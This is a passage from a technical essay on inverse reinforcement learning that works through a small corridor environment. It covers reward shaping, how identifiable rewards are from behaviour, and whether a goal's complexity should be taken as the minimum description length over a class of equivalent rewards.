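for any function ν of the states. To check this, pick any ν, define r by the formula, and put ν in place of V in the soft Bellman equation. The right-hand side becomes log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + ν(s)), which is ν(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So ν solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, so ν is the agent's value function and π is its policy. Two rewards for the same policy therefore differ only by shaping, with the difference of their ν functions as the potential, apart from its sign.

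The free numbers are the values of ν, one per state, so the corridor has four. The other four numbers come from the policy, which gives one probability per state.

The next table shows the soft-optimal policy for R0 with λ = 1. The agent is quite erratic at this noise level but still tends to go right.

| Square | Action | Probability | log π | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.396 | −0.926 | 0 |
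| 1 | right | 0.604 | −0.504 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0.248 | −1.396 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.752 | −0.285 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 0.176 | −1.739 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.824 | −0.193 | 0 |
| 4 | left | 0.135 | −2.002 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 0.865 | −0.145 | 1 |

The values of ν that turn the log π column into R0 are 9.265, 9.734, 10.499 and 11.451 for squares 1 to 4. For example, the reward for pushing right on square 4 is −0.145 + 11.451 − 0.9 × 11.451 = 1.

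### A reward that restates the behaviour

Setting ν to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which always belongs to the set. Any policy that gives every action a non-zero probability is therefore soft-optimal for a reward that merely restates the policy. This is the noisy counterpart of rewarding a lamp for flickering as it does. In the corridor, this reward has eight non-zero entries and takes 67.2 bits to write down, against 14.2 for R0, though both produce identical behaviour.

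An agent with this reward has no reason to plan, because its expected total of rewards and bonuses is zero from every state. It can choose by the immediate reward alone, so log π yields the policy π for any discount factor. An observer in a single environment can't tell whether the agent is far-sighted and wants to push against the right-hand wall, or ignores the future and likes each move exactly as much as the table shows.

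Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the candidate rewards are the log-policies of some class of policies, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting a policy from that class directly to the data. In that case, a close fit is not evidence that the agent has a goal, because copying the behaviour would have fitted just as well.

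### The same result in econometrics

Economists found this ambiguity long before machine learning researchers did. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person chooses repeatedly among a few options and maximises a reward plus random shocks that only the person can see. In a classic example, John Rust modelled a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model gives the same choice probabilities as the soft-optimal model if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Economists attribute the randomness in the choices to hidden shocks, while computer scientists attribute it to an entropy bonus.

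Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, that two rewards with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) restates their theorem: once the discounting and the reward for one reference action are fixed, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the choices. This holds for any way of discounting, so choices alone don't determine the discount factor either. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recovers it by adding assumptions about the shape of the reward.

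*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the formula to tasks with a deadline, where the policy, the reward and ν may all change from step to step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theory to continuous states and actions.

### What narrows the set

Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in a second. Suppose someone swaps the controls on squares 1 to 3, so that pushing left now moves the agent to the right. An agent with R0 switches to mostly pushing left on those squares. An agent with the reward log π still mostly pushes right, so it drifts to the left-hand wall.

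Cao and colleagues worked out when policies from two environments are enough to recover a reward. If two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different dynamics or discounts, any change to the reward that leaves both policies the same must be shaping in both environments. If adding a constant is the only such change, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test checks whether a matrix built from the dynamics and the discounts has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

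The corridor passes the test if the dynamics stay the same and the two discounts are 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose potentials w and u produce the same change to the reward at the two discounts, so that 0.9w(s') − w(s) = 0.8u(s') − u(s) for every move. Then 0.9w(s') − 0.8u(s') equals w(s) − u(s), which doesn't depend on the action. So 0.9w − 0.8u has the same value on both squares the agent can reach from s. These pairs are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4, which connect all the squares, so 0.9w − 0.8u equals some constant k everywhere. Then w − u also equals k everywhere, so w = 2k and the change to the reward is constant.

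Cao and colleagues warn that, in practice, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly degenerate. Rolland and colleagues found a case where the reward cannot be fully recovered from any number of agents. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, a bonus for rainy days affects no decision, so behaviour cannot reveal it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the idea of several environments to games, where the learner's own moves create different environments for the other player, and recovers only the part of the reward that matters strategically.

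A deadline can make it possible to recover a reward without observing the agent in extra environments. The agent's last choice depends only on the immediate rewards and any final payoff, while its earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Cao and colleagues proved that these choices can determine the reward function up to a constant if the function is the same at every step and the final payoff is known. Their conditions hold for an agent that starts on square 1 of the corridor with four or more steps left.

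One can also restrict which rewards are allowed. Cao and colleagues showed that if the reward depends only on the state and actions have deterministic results, the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the states are linked as they are in the corridor. But there may be no state-only reward that explains the behaviour. In the corridor, such a reward exists only if the log-odds of going right on squares 1 and 3 have the same sum as those on squares 2 and 4. For the agent in the table, the sums are 1.97 and 2.97, so no state-only reward explains what it does.

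Economists usually choose a normalisation, which picks one reward from the set without ruling out any behaviour. They fix the reward of one action in each state, often the action of doing nothing, and Kang shows that the policy, the dynamics and the discount then determine the rest of the reward. The choice of action changes the bit count: fixing every move to the left at 0 gives R0, which takes 14.2 bits, while fixing every move to the right at 0 gives R0 shaped with the optimal return, which takes 41.3 bits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward in the set gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. The choice of normalisation matters, according to the paper, when the environment changes or when someone wants to interpret the structure of the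 reward, and the reward's length is part of that structure.

### When the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong in a new environment if successor redistribution leaves the data it was learned from unchanged, as it does for all policies in a fixed environment. For every state and action whose outcome probabilities change, the learned reward can have any average value in the new environment.

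The proof uses the freedom to assign different rewards to different next states. In the slippery corridor, suppose the reward is x when a push to the right on square 2 succeeds and −4x when it fails. The push succeeds with probability 0.8, so the average reward is zero. If the floor dries and the push always succeeds, the average becomes x, which can be any number. If the probability of success rises only to 0.81, the average becomes 0.81x − 0.19 × 4x = 0.05x, which can still be any number. An average of 10, for example, requires x = 200. In general, if two probability distributions over the next states differ, rewards can be chosen that keep the average under the first fixed and give any desired average under the second.

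Rewards of the form r(s,a) do not allow redistribution, so the theorem does not apply to them. They can still lead to the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change, because the shaping term then contains an average over the old dynamics. If square 3 of the slippery corridor has a potential of 100 and the other squares have 0, pushing right on square 2 gains 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. This shaping is harmless while the floor stays slippery. Once the floor is dry, harmless shaping would require a gain of 90, so the agent in effect loses 18 for each push from square 2 to square 3. Walking on to the right-hand wall is worth only 8.1 from there, so an optimal agent that starts on square 1 or 2 never crosses to square 3.

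## Should complexity be the minimum over all equivalent rewards?

In the corridor code, R0 takes 14.2 bits, R0 shaped with the optimal return takes 41.3, and R0 shaped with Φ(s) = s takes 67.2. The three rewards rank all policies the same way, so if we use the complexity of one of them as the complexity of the goal, we are partly measuring an arbitrary choice of how to write the reward.

The obvious fix is to give every reward in an equivalence class the length of the shortest one, called the class minimum. Here, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way in a known environment, though most of the argument also works for other relations. The class minimum for R0 is 14.2 bits, because the only shorter reward in the corridor code is zero everywhere, which makes all policies tie and so belongs to another class.

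Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed the same move for a different purpose. They wanted people to be able to read a reward that a machine had learned, and shaping can make even a simple reward unreadable. So they replace the learned reward r with the equivalent reward that has the lowest cost J, where J measures how hard a reward is to understand:

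$$r'=\underset{\hat r\sim r}{\arg\min}\;J(\hat r)$$

Kolmogorov complexity theory has an older precedent for taking the minimum. In *Logical operations and Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen and Vereshchagin (2001) define the complexity of a set of strings as the smallest complexity of any string in it. They treat the set as a problem, "Generate any element", and its complexity as the length of the shortest program that solves it. For a class of rewards, the problem is to write down any reward that ranks the policies in the right order.

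### No longest member and no useful average

The maximum could not replace the minimum, because complexity has no maximum over a class of equivalent rewards. Suppose someone tosses a coin 4,000 times and uses the results as the binary digits of the corridor's four potentials, 1,000 digits for each square. Anyone who has the shaped reward and knows R0 can recover the potentials. After subtracting R0, the reward for pushing against the left-hand wall is (0.9 − 1)Φ(1), which gives Φ(1), and the rewards for moving right on squares 1, 2 and 3 then give the other potentials in turn. A few fixed instructions therefore turn any program that prints the shaped reward into one that prints the 4,000 tosses. Most sequences of 4,000 tosses have no description much shorter than 4,000 bits, so the shaped reward usually has none either. With more tosses, the reward's complexity can be made as large as we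 like.

An incompressible scale factor has the same effect. Multiplying R0 by a number with a million random digits makes that number the reward's one non-zero entry, so any program that prints the reward must print all of those digits.

By contrast, the two shaped rewards encoded above have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity as R0, because a program can compute the optimal return from R0, and Φ(s) = s takes a single instruction. They have long descriptions in the corridor code only because the code lists entries one by one and cannot exploit a pattern in them.

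Averaging complexity over the class does not work either. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so for any given length, only finitely many members of a class have shorter programs. The average program length of the first N members on any list therefore grows without limit as N grows.

Weighting each member by 2^−K, which favours short rewards, still gives an infinite average. A program can find the nth member by counting along a list, so that member's complexity is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. The nth member therefore adds at least a constant times 1/(n log n) to the weighted sum of lengths, and the sum of these terms over all n diverges. Other weights would give a finite average, but it would depend on the choice of weights. A minimum always exists because program lengths are non-negative whole numbers.

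### What the minimum measures

A short lemma identifies the object whose complexity the class minimum measures. The lemma is not from a published paper, but its steps are standard in Kolmogorov complexity theory. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rational transition probabilities, discount and rewards. It also assumes that sender and receiver both know the environment, so every program receives a description of the environment as input and need not contain one.

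The proof needs the restriction to rational numbers because it must decide whether two rewards are equivalent, and no program can decide whether two arbitrary real numbers are equal. Shaw and colleagues point out that one can still define the complexity of a real-valued function as the length of the shortest program that approximates it to any requested precision.

A canonical form is the one reward that a fixed procedure picks to represent a class of equivalent rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a canonicalisation function as a linear map that changes a reward only by shaping and successor redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways. Dividing the result by its largest absolute entry also removes the scale and keeps all the numbers rational, whereas dividing by its Euclidean length may introduce a square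 root. One canonical form of R0 assigns −0.384, −0.81, −0.9 and −1 to the four moves to the left and 0 to the moves to the right.

Let C be a program that computes canonical forms, and write K_min(R) for the smallest Kolmogorov complexity of any reward equivalent to R. Then

$$K_{\min}(R)\;\le\;K(C(R))\;\le\;K_{\min}(R)+c$$

where the constant c is the same for every reward and every environment. The first inequality holds because C(R) is a member of the class. For the second, take the shortest program that prints any member of the class, and run C on its output. Since that member is equivalent to R, the result is C(R). The combined program exceeds the shortest one only by the length of C and a few instructions that join the two.

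The lemma doesn't require C to be linear or fast. If a program can decide whether two rewards are equivalent, it can go through a fixed list of all rational rewards and print the first one equivalent to R. This is a canonical form, though computing it this way is too slow to be practical.

By the same reasoning, the class minimum equals, up to a constant, the complexity of whatever the class preserves. Take the class of all rewards with the same optimal actions in every state. A program can compute the optimal actions from the shortest member by solving the Bellman equation. Another program can take a list of the optimal actions and search through all rational rewards until it finds one that makes exactly these actions optimal. Both programs have a fixed length, so the class minimum and the complexity of the optimal actions differ by at most a constant.

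For classes that preserve the ranking of all policies, the ranking is infinite, but a program can still represent it by taking any two policies with rational probabilities and returning which is better, or that they tie. Given a reward, the program only has to calculate two expected returns. To recover a reward from the ranking, we again search the list, and the search needs a test that finishes. In the corridor, a policy's expected return is a linear function on a four-dimensional region of occupancy measures. For a non-zero candidate, we choose three pairs of policies that tie under it and differ in independent directions, plus one pair that does not tie. If the given ranking agrees on all four pairs, the candidate is correct, because two linear functions that are constant along the same three directions are multiples of each other, and the fourth pair fixes the sign. If the candidate makes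 all policies tie, four ties in independent directions are enough to confirm it.

This result somewhat weakens Ng and Russell's remark that rewards are often more parsimonious than policies. If a class preserves only the optimal actions, its minimum is, up to a constant, the complexity of those actions. A short reward for chess therefore implies an equally short program for perfect play, although the program would be far too slow to run. A few lines that check for checkmate are much shorter than an enormous table of moves because the policy is written as a table instead of a program. If the rules are known and running time is ignored, the reward has no particular advantage in complexity over the policy.

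### A constant larger than the example

A result that holds only up to a constant can be uninformative in a small case, because the constant can be larger than the differences being compared. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov, who in 1965 doubted that anyone could choose the language for measuring complexity in a non-arbitrary way, but expected reasonable choices to differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". That is precise enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but in the corridor code, R0 and its most complex equivalent are only 53 bits apart.

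A stricter definition of a good language does not remove the choice of language. Kolmogorov required only that the language be optimal, which means that no other language gives descriptions shorter by more than a constant. Ray Solomonoff had also required that adding a fixed prefix to programs make the language imitate any other. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow the same complexity functions. They also note that some languages meeting Solomonoff's requirement make every string's complexity even and others make it odd, so a one-bit difference between two rewards means nothing by itself.

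If the class preserves only the optimal actions, the lemma is uninformative for the corridor alone. The optimal actions on each square can be left, right or both, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible classes. Identifying a class by its number in a list takes 6.3 bits, far less than the length of any program that computes a canonical form. The lemma becomes informative for families of increasingly large environments, where the complexities grow and the constant stays the same. Shaw and colleagues note the same limitation of their own results on neural networks, which hold up to a constant that becomes negligible only for complex data.

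With practical codes, there isn't even a constant bound on how far the canonical form's length can exceed the class minimum. In the corridor code, the canonical form of R0 has four non-zero entries and takes 41.3 bits, while the class minimum is 14.2. In a corridor of a thousand squares, the reward for pushing right at the far end takes about 30 bits. Its canonical form has a thousand non-zero entries and takes about 10,000 bits, even at 8 bits per value, which is too few to tell a thousand different values apart. The gap grows with the corridor because the code cannot express the rule behind the entries. A general programming language can, since each entry is 0.9 times the next, except the one at the left-hand wall.

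So with a practical code, one can't find the class minimum by computing a canonical form and counting its bits. One has to search the class. Shaw and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function. A code can be excellent in theory if it gives one of these settings a short description, even if it gives most of the others absurdly long ones. They warn that such a code may be useless for comparing finished networks that nobody trained to have short descriptions in it. The same warning applies to a reward that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm happens to return.

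### Adding up the class

A Bayesian would object that the minimum ignores all members but one. If each reward has a prior probability, the probability of a class is the sum over its members, and many moderately simple rewards might outweigh a single very simple one. With the universal prior, which gives a reward R the weight 2^−K(R), the weight of a class is

$$P(R)=\sum_{R'\sim R}2^{-K(R')}$$

and −log₂ P(R) is the corresponding length in bits.

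For this prior, the sum and the minimum agree up to a constant. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so −log₂ P(R) is at most K_min(R). The other direction follows from the coding theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. By this theorem, if a program can approximate a set of weights from below and the weights add up to at most 1, then any object with weight q has complexity at most −log₂ q plus a constant. The class weights meet this condition. To approximate them from below, one runs all programs in parallel. Whenever a program halts and prints a reward, one computes the reward's canonical form and adds the program's weight to that class, counting only the shortest program found so far for each reward. So the canonical form has complexity at most −log₂ P(R) plus a constant, and the class minimum is no larger than that. Shaw and colleagues use this argument for functions that many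 programs compute.

So the long members of a class, however many there are, increase its weight by at most a fixed factor. If their total weight were much greater than the shortest member's, the coding theorem would imply a shorter description of the canonical form, which is a contradiction.

In a practical code, the length of a class's shortest member can differ from the length implied by the class's total probability, as it does in the corridor. The corridor code also defines a prior, in which a reward of L bits has probability 2^−L, and these probabilities add up to exactly 1. If half of the 256 values on the shared list are positive, the class of R0 contains 128 rewards with a single positive entry for pushing right on square 4, each 14.2 bits long. Their total probability is 1/144, which corresponds to 7.2 bits. All the longer members together add less than one per cent to that probability.

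The sum is 7 bits lower because only the sign of the entry, not its size, affects the ranking of policies. With 16 bits for each value instead of 8, the class minimum would rise to 22.2 bits and the sum would stay at 7.2. The sum is the better measure on this point because the precision of the shared list is not part of anyone's goal. Fixing the scale before counting would give the minimum much the same benefit.

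### Gaussian and Laplace priors

Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually puts a prior directly on the reward values. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems in which most states have negligible rewards. Both priors favour values near zero. The Gaussian penalises the sum of the squared values (the squared L2 norm), and the Laplace penalises the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm).

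Under a Gaussian prior, the total weight of a class has a simple form if only shaping and successor redistribution count as equivalent. The members of the class then form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, and one member, R_min, lies closest to the origin. Any other member is R_min + w, where w is a shift along the surface at right angles to R_min. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared norms add, so the integral over the class splits into two factors:

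$$\int e^{-\lVert R_{\min}+w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,dw \;=\; e^{-\lVert R_{\min}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\int e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,dw$$

The second factor is the same for every class, so the weight of a class depends only on its member with the smallest L2 norm. Comparing classes by the sum or by the minimum therefore gives the same result here. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any weighted L2 norm, exactly one member of each class has the smallest norm, and that choosing this member gives a canonicalisation function.

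Small and short are different properties, however. The table compares five rewards from the class of R0, over the eight possible moves.

| Reward | Non-zero entries | Bits | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 | 14.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped with potential 10 on square 4 only | 2 | 24.0 | 19 | 181 |
| Shaped with the optimal return | 4 | 41.3 | 5.88 | 9.43 |
| Shaped with Φ(s) = s | 8 | 67.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
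| Smallest L2 norm | 8 | 67.2 | 1.74 | 0.87 |

The member of smallest L2 norm gives 0.87 for pushing right on square 4 and between −0.09 and −0.17 for each of the other moves. It reduces the one large entry a little and spreads small penalties over the rest, because squaring makes one large number count for more than several small ones. It has the highest complexity a reward can have in the corridor code. The reward in the second row, 9 for stepping onto square 4 and −10 for stepping off it, is one of the least complex in the class but has by far the largest norm.

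A Gaussian prior has a further weakness if positive scaling also counts as an equivalence. Each equivalence class then corresponds to a direction in the space that remains after removing shaping. A Gaussian with the same spread for every entry is the same in every direction, so it gives every non-trivial ranking of policies the same probability density, even though the prior was meant to favour simple rewards.

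With a Laplace prior, the most likely member of a class is the one with the smallest L1 norm, which for the corridor is R0. A potential of size x on square 4 lowers the reward for pushing right there by at most 0.1x, but adds at least 0.19x to the absolute rewards for moving between squares 3 and 4, whatever the potential of square 3, so no shaping can bring the L1 norm below 1. In this case the most likely reward also has the shortest description, but the two lower rows of the table show that a smaller L1 norm does not always mean fewer bits. The total weight of a class also does not depend only on its most likely member, since absolute values do not split into two parts as squares do. If the class includes positive scalings, one has to fix the scale first, because halving every entry always makes the reward more probable and so the class has no most likely member.

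Ramachandran and Amir, who traced Ng and Russell's algorithm to a Laplace prior, preferred to average over rewards because a single peak may poorly represent a distribution with several. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the most likely reward. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always jumps back to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. Averaging the rewards that are plausible given this behaviour produces a reward whose best policy chooses the jump at the left end, which the expert never does. The most likely reward leads to the expert's policy.

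Choi and Kim's objection does not apply to summing probabilities over an equivalence class. Their example averages rewards that lead to different policies, including some that contradict the data. The sum includes only equivalent rewards, and it gives the probability of the class rather than a new reward.

### The reward the agent really uses

A stronger objection to minimising is that the minimum may be the complexity of a reward the agent does not have. Suppose an engineer trains a robot in the corridor on R0 shaped with Φ(s) = s, and stores all eight numbers in the robot's memory. The class minimum is 14.2 bits, but the stored reward takes 67.2 bits in the same code. People may produce shaped rewards without meaning to. Jenner and Gleave note that human feedback may already be shaped, because people tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it.

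Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a way to separate the two questions, using the distinction in linguistics between form (syntax) and meaning (semantics). "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. In reinforcement learning, they treat the reward as a goal's form and the preferences over policies that the reward expresses as the goal's meaning. Potential shaping changes the form but keeps the meaning. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets the goal of beating the previous day's time. This is potential shaping only if the runner also dislikes being slower than the day before. Otherwise the runner could keep earning reward by slowing down and then improving again, much as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

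In these terms, the length of a particular reward depends on its form, while the minimum length over all equivalent rewards depends only on their shared meaning. By the lemma, this minimum equals the complexity of the preferences, up to a constant. Abel and Ho do not propose such a measure, but they suggest that an account of goals that starts from preferences might have to consider description length, which they call "somewhat absent thus far".

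They also argue that form matters because equivalent goals can differ in how easily an agent can use them. For example, eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal, but the second is a better starting point for a plan because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Someone studying how an agent thinks would miss this difference if they replaced the agent's goal with its shortest equivalent.

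Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward, so there is nothing to minimise over. Abel and Ho recall a theorem, proved by Abel and other colleagues in 2021, that in any finite environment one can divide the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no reward of the usual kind gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. For example, suppose a signal has two lamps that light up in turn, each either red or green, and the acceptable policies are those that show the same colour on both. A policy's return is the sum of a contribution from each lamp, so red–red and green–green together have the same total return as red–green and green–red. The first two therefore cannot both have higher returns than the last two, which means no reward expresses the rule "same colour on both", even though the rule is short.

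The other difficulty is that shaping leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged only if the agent optimises well. Jenner and Gleave point out that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an algorithm may learn different policies from two rewards that are equivalent in theory. They expect this to matter most where good policies are hard to find.

An extreme case is a learner in the corridor that compares only immediate rewards. Under R0 it has no preference between left and right on squares 1 to 3. If the designer shapes R0 with the optimal return, the learner goes right everywhere. With Φ(s) = −2s instead, it goes left everywhere, even on square 4, where pushing right gives an immediate reward of 1.8 and stepping left gives 2.6. The three rewards have the same class minimum, but the learner behaves differently under each.

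This is an objection to the choice of equivalence relation more than to the minimum. An observer who knows how the learner works can tell these three rewards apart by watching it, so they should not be in one class. One can instead treat two rewards as equivalent if this particular learner ends up with the same policy under both. If a program can compute what the learner does, the lemma applies to these classes too. However, the measured complexity of the goal then depends on a model of how the learner errs.

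For an observer who sees only behaviour, the class minimum is also a lower bound on the length of the agent's reward, provided that reward belongs to the class. Someone who can read the robot's memory can also measure the excess over the minimum, which is 53 bits for the robot trained with Φ(s) = s. Part of such an excess may be useful to the agent, since it can identify the best move without planning if the potential is the optimal return. A random potential can take up just as many bits without containing any information about the task.

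## Which rewards should count as equivalent for this purpose?

The minimum complexity in an equivalence class depends on which rewards the class contains. If we widen the equivalence relation to treat more rewards as equivalent, each new class is a union of old classes, and its minimum is the smallest of their minimums. Widening the relation can therefore lower the minimum for a given reward's class but never raise it.

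The reward of −1 for every move left in the corridor and 0 for every move right has four non-zero entries and takes 41.3 bits. No reward that ranks all policies the same way has fewer non-zero entries. Its four curls are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and a single entry changes only one curl or pushes two neighbouring curls in opposite directions, so three entries can't make all four positive. But if rewards only need the same optimal actions to be equivalent, the class also includes R0 and the minimum drops to 14.2 bits, even though the agent and its reward haven't changed.

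### Four ways to draw the line

| Rewards that count as the same | What they share | What the minimum measures |
|---|---|---|
| Those that differ only by shaping and scaling | Preferences over all lotteries of paths, under any dynamics | The complexity of those preferences |
| Those with the same policy ordering in one environment | The ranking of all policies there | The complexity of the ranking |
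| Those with the same optimal actions in one environment | The set of best actions in each state | The complexity of the table of best actions |
| All those for which a given policy is optimal | One policy that none of them can improve on | Nothing, because the zero reward always qualifies |

The entries in the last column hold up to a constant, by the lemma on class minima.

Comparing the four in bits requires the corridor code to cover all 32 combinations of square, action and next square, because shaping and scaling alone don't allow a free choice of rewards for impossible moves. A reward with k non-zero entries takes log₂ 33 + log₂ C(32, k) + 8k bits, where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries out of 32. The next table gives the minimum for three rewards that all make going right the best policy.

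| Reward | Shaping and scaling | Same ranking | Same optimal actions | Policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for pushing right on square 4 and staying there | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 for pushing right on square 4, wherever the agent lands | 52.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| −1 for each of the four possible moves left | 52.2 | 52.2 | 18.0 | 5.0 |

The first two rewards both complete R0, which so far had values only for the eight possible moves. They differ only on moves that never happen in the corridor. If someone replaces the right-hand wall with a chute that drops the agent back on square 1, the first reward gives nothing for any policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. The second still rewards each push into the chute, so the agent keeps doing laps. Shaping and scaling keep this difference, which takes 34 bits, and the other three options discard it.

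### Keeping only the optimal actions

Every class of rewards with the same optimal actions contains a reward that gives 0 for each optimal action and −1 for every other action. This reward satisfies the condition for an optimality-preserving transformation with ψ = 0 everywhere. It keeps the same actions optimal because an agent can collect 0 forever by choosing them and loses 1 whenever it chooses anything else.

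This reward shortens the proof that the class minimum equals, up to a constant, the complexity of the table of optimal actions. A program that starts from the table can write 0 or −1 in each place instead of searching for a matching reward.

It is also easy to count the classes. In each state, the optimal actions can be any non-empty subset of the actions, and the reward of 0 and −1 shows that every combination occurs. The number of classes is therefore

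$$\big(2^{|A|}-1\big)^{|S|}$$

For the corridor, this gives the 81 classes and 6.3 bits from before. Sixteen of the classes have a single best action on every square, and the other 65 have a tie on at least one square.

These 6.3 bits are the maximum, however intricate the agent's reward is. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for moving left on squares 2 to 4, and subtracts a fraction with a thousand random binary digits for moving left on square 1. The optimal actions are still to go right everywhere, but all those digits affect the ranking of policies, so every reward with the same ranking has a complexity of about a thousand bits or more.

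The class with "right" as the only best action on each square contains both R0 and the reward of −1 for every move left. Written as a rule, the second is shorter because it doesn't have to name a square. For example, a code could use one bit for whether the rule names a square, two for which square, one for whether it names an action, one for which action, and eight for the value. R0 then takes 13 bits and "−1 for left" takes 11. With a thousand squares, R0 needs about 21 bits and the other rule still needs 11, although a language with a short word for "last square" would narrow the gap. The code that lists entries one by one reverses the order, with 14.2 bits for R0 and 41.3 for "−1 for left".

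The aim under R0 is to reach the right-hand wall and push against it, while the aim under "−1 for left" is never to go left, whichever square the agent is on. The two rules rank bad policies differently. An example, for an agent that starts on a random square, is a policy that flips a fair coin at every step and one that goes right on squares 1 to 3 and left on square 4.

| Policy | Average return under R0 | Average return under "−1 for left" |
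|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin at every step | 1.25 | −5 |
| Right on squares 1 to 3, left on square 4 | 0 | −4.5 |

The coin-flipper sometimes pushes against the right-hand wall, the only thing R0 rewards. The other policy never does, but it goes left less often. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has rewards that disagree in this way, with the same optimal actions but different rankings of the policies.

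### The zero reward

Research on inverse reinforcement learning often uses the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised this set in 2000, and later papers call it the feasible reward set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines it as the rewards for which the expert's policy has the highest value from the starting state. This set suits an observer who sees an agent take one action in each state and can't tell whether another action would have been just as good.

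These sets overlap, so they are not equivalence classes. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it belongs to both the set for "always go right" and the set for "always go left". If sharing an optimal policy made two rewards equivalent, R0 would be equivalent to the zero reward, and the zero reward would be equivalent to a reward of 1 for pushing left on square 1. R0 would then be equivalent to that reward, even though they share no optimal policy.

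The minimum over such a set is useless as a measure of complexity. The zero reward is the shortest in every set, so every policy gets the same score, whether it walks to a wall or follows an elaborate path. Requiring equivalent rewards to have exactly the same optimal actions avoids this problem, because the zero reward, which makes all actions tie, then falls in a separate class.

Excluding the zero reward by name does not help much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the feasible set geometrically, as a cone of rewards that satisfy

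$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[d_e(s,a)-d(s,a)\big]\ge 0$$

for the occupancy measure d of every policy, where d_e is the expert's own. To remove the freedom of scale, the paper considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. That excludes zero but admits a reward of 1/8 for each of the corridor's eight moves, which makes all policies tie as well. In the corridor code this reward takes 67.2 bits, but in an ordinary programming language it is one short instruction.

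A two-part code handles the problem better because it also counts the bits needed to specify the choices that the reward leaves open. In the corridor, the zero reward takes 3.2 bits and the policy another 4, for a total of 7.2. R0 takes 14.2 bits and leaves no choices open, so the zero reward still has the lower total. But each extra square adds one bit to the policy and very little to R0, so R0 has the lower total once the corridor has at least 13 squares.

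The set gets larger still if the observer doubts that the agent optimises at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as whatever turns a reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. So if the planner is unknown, no behaviour rules out any reward.

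They then ask whether it helps to look for the simplest combination of planner and reward, and show that it doesn't. Three degenerate pairs come within a small constant of the shortest possible description:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero
- a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
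- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

The proof is similar to the one for the table of optimal actions. We can compute the policy in one short step from any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, then compute each degenerate pair from the policy in a few more. If the policy takes the only optimal action in each state, subtracting 1 from the reward in the second pair gives the reward of 0 and −1 described above. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that reversing the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner to match gives a pair of about the same complexity. So we can't use simplicity to determine even whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

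### The case for a narrow relation

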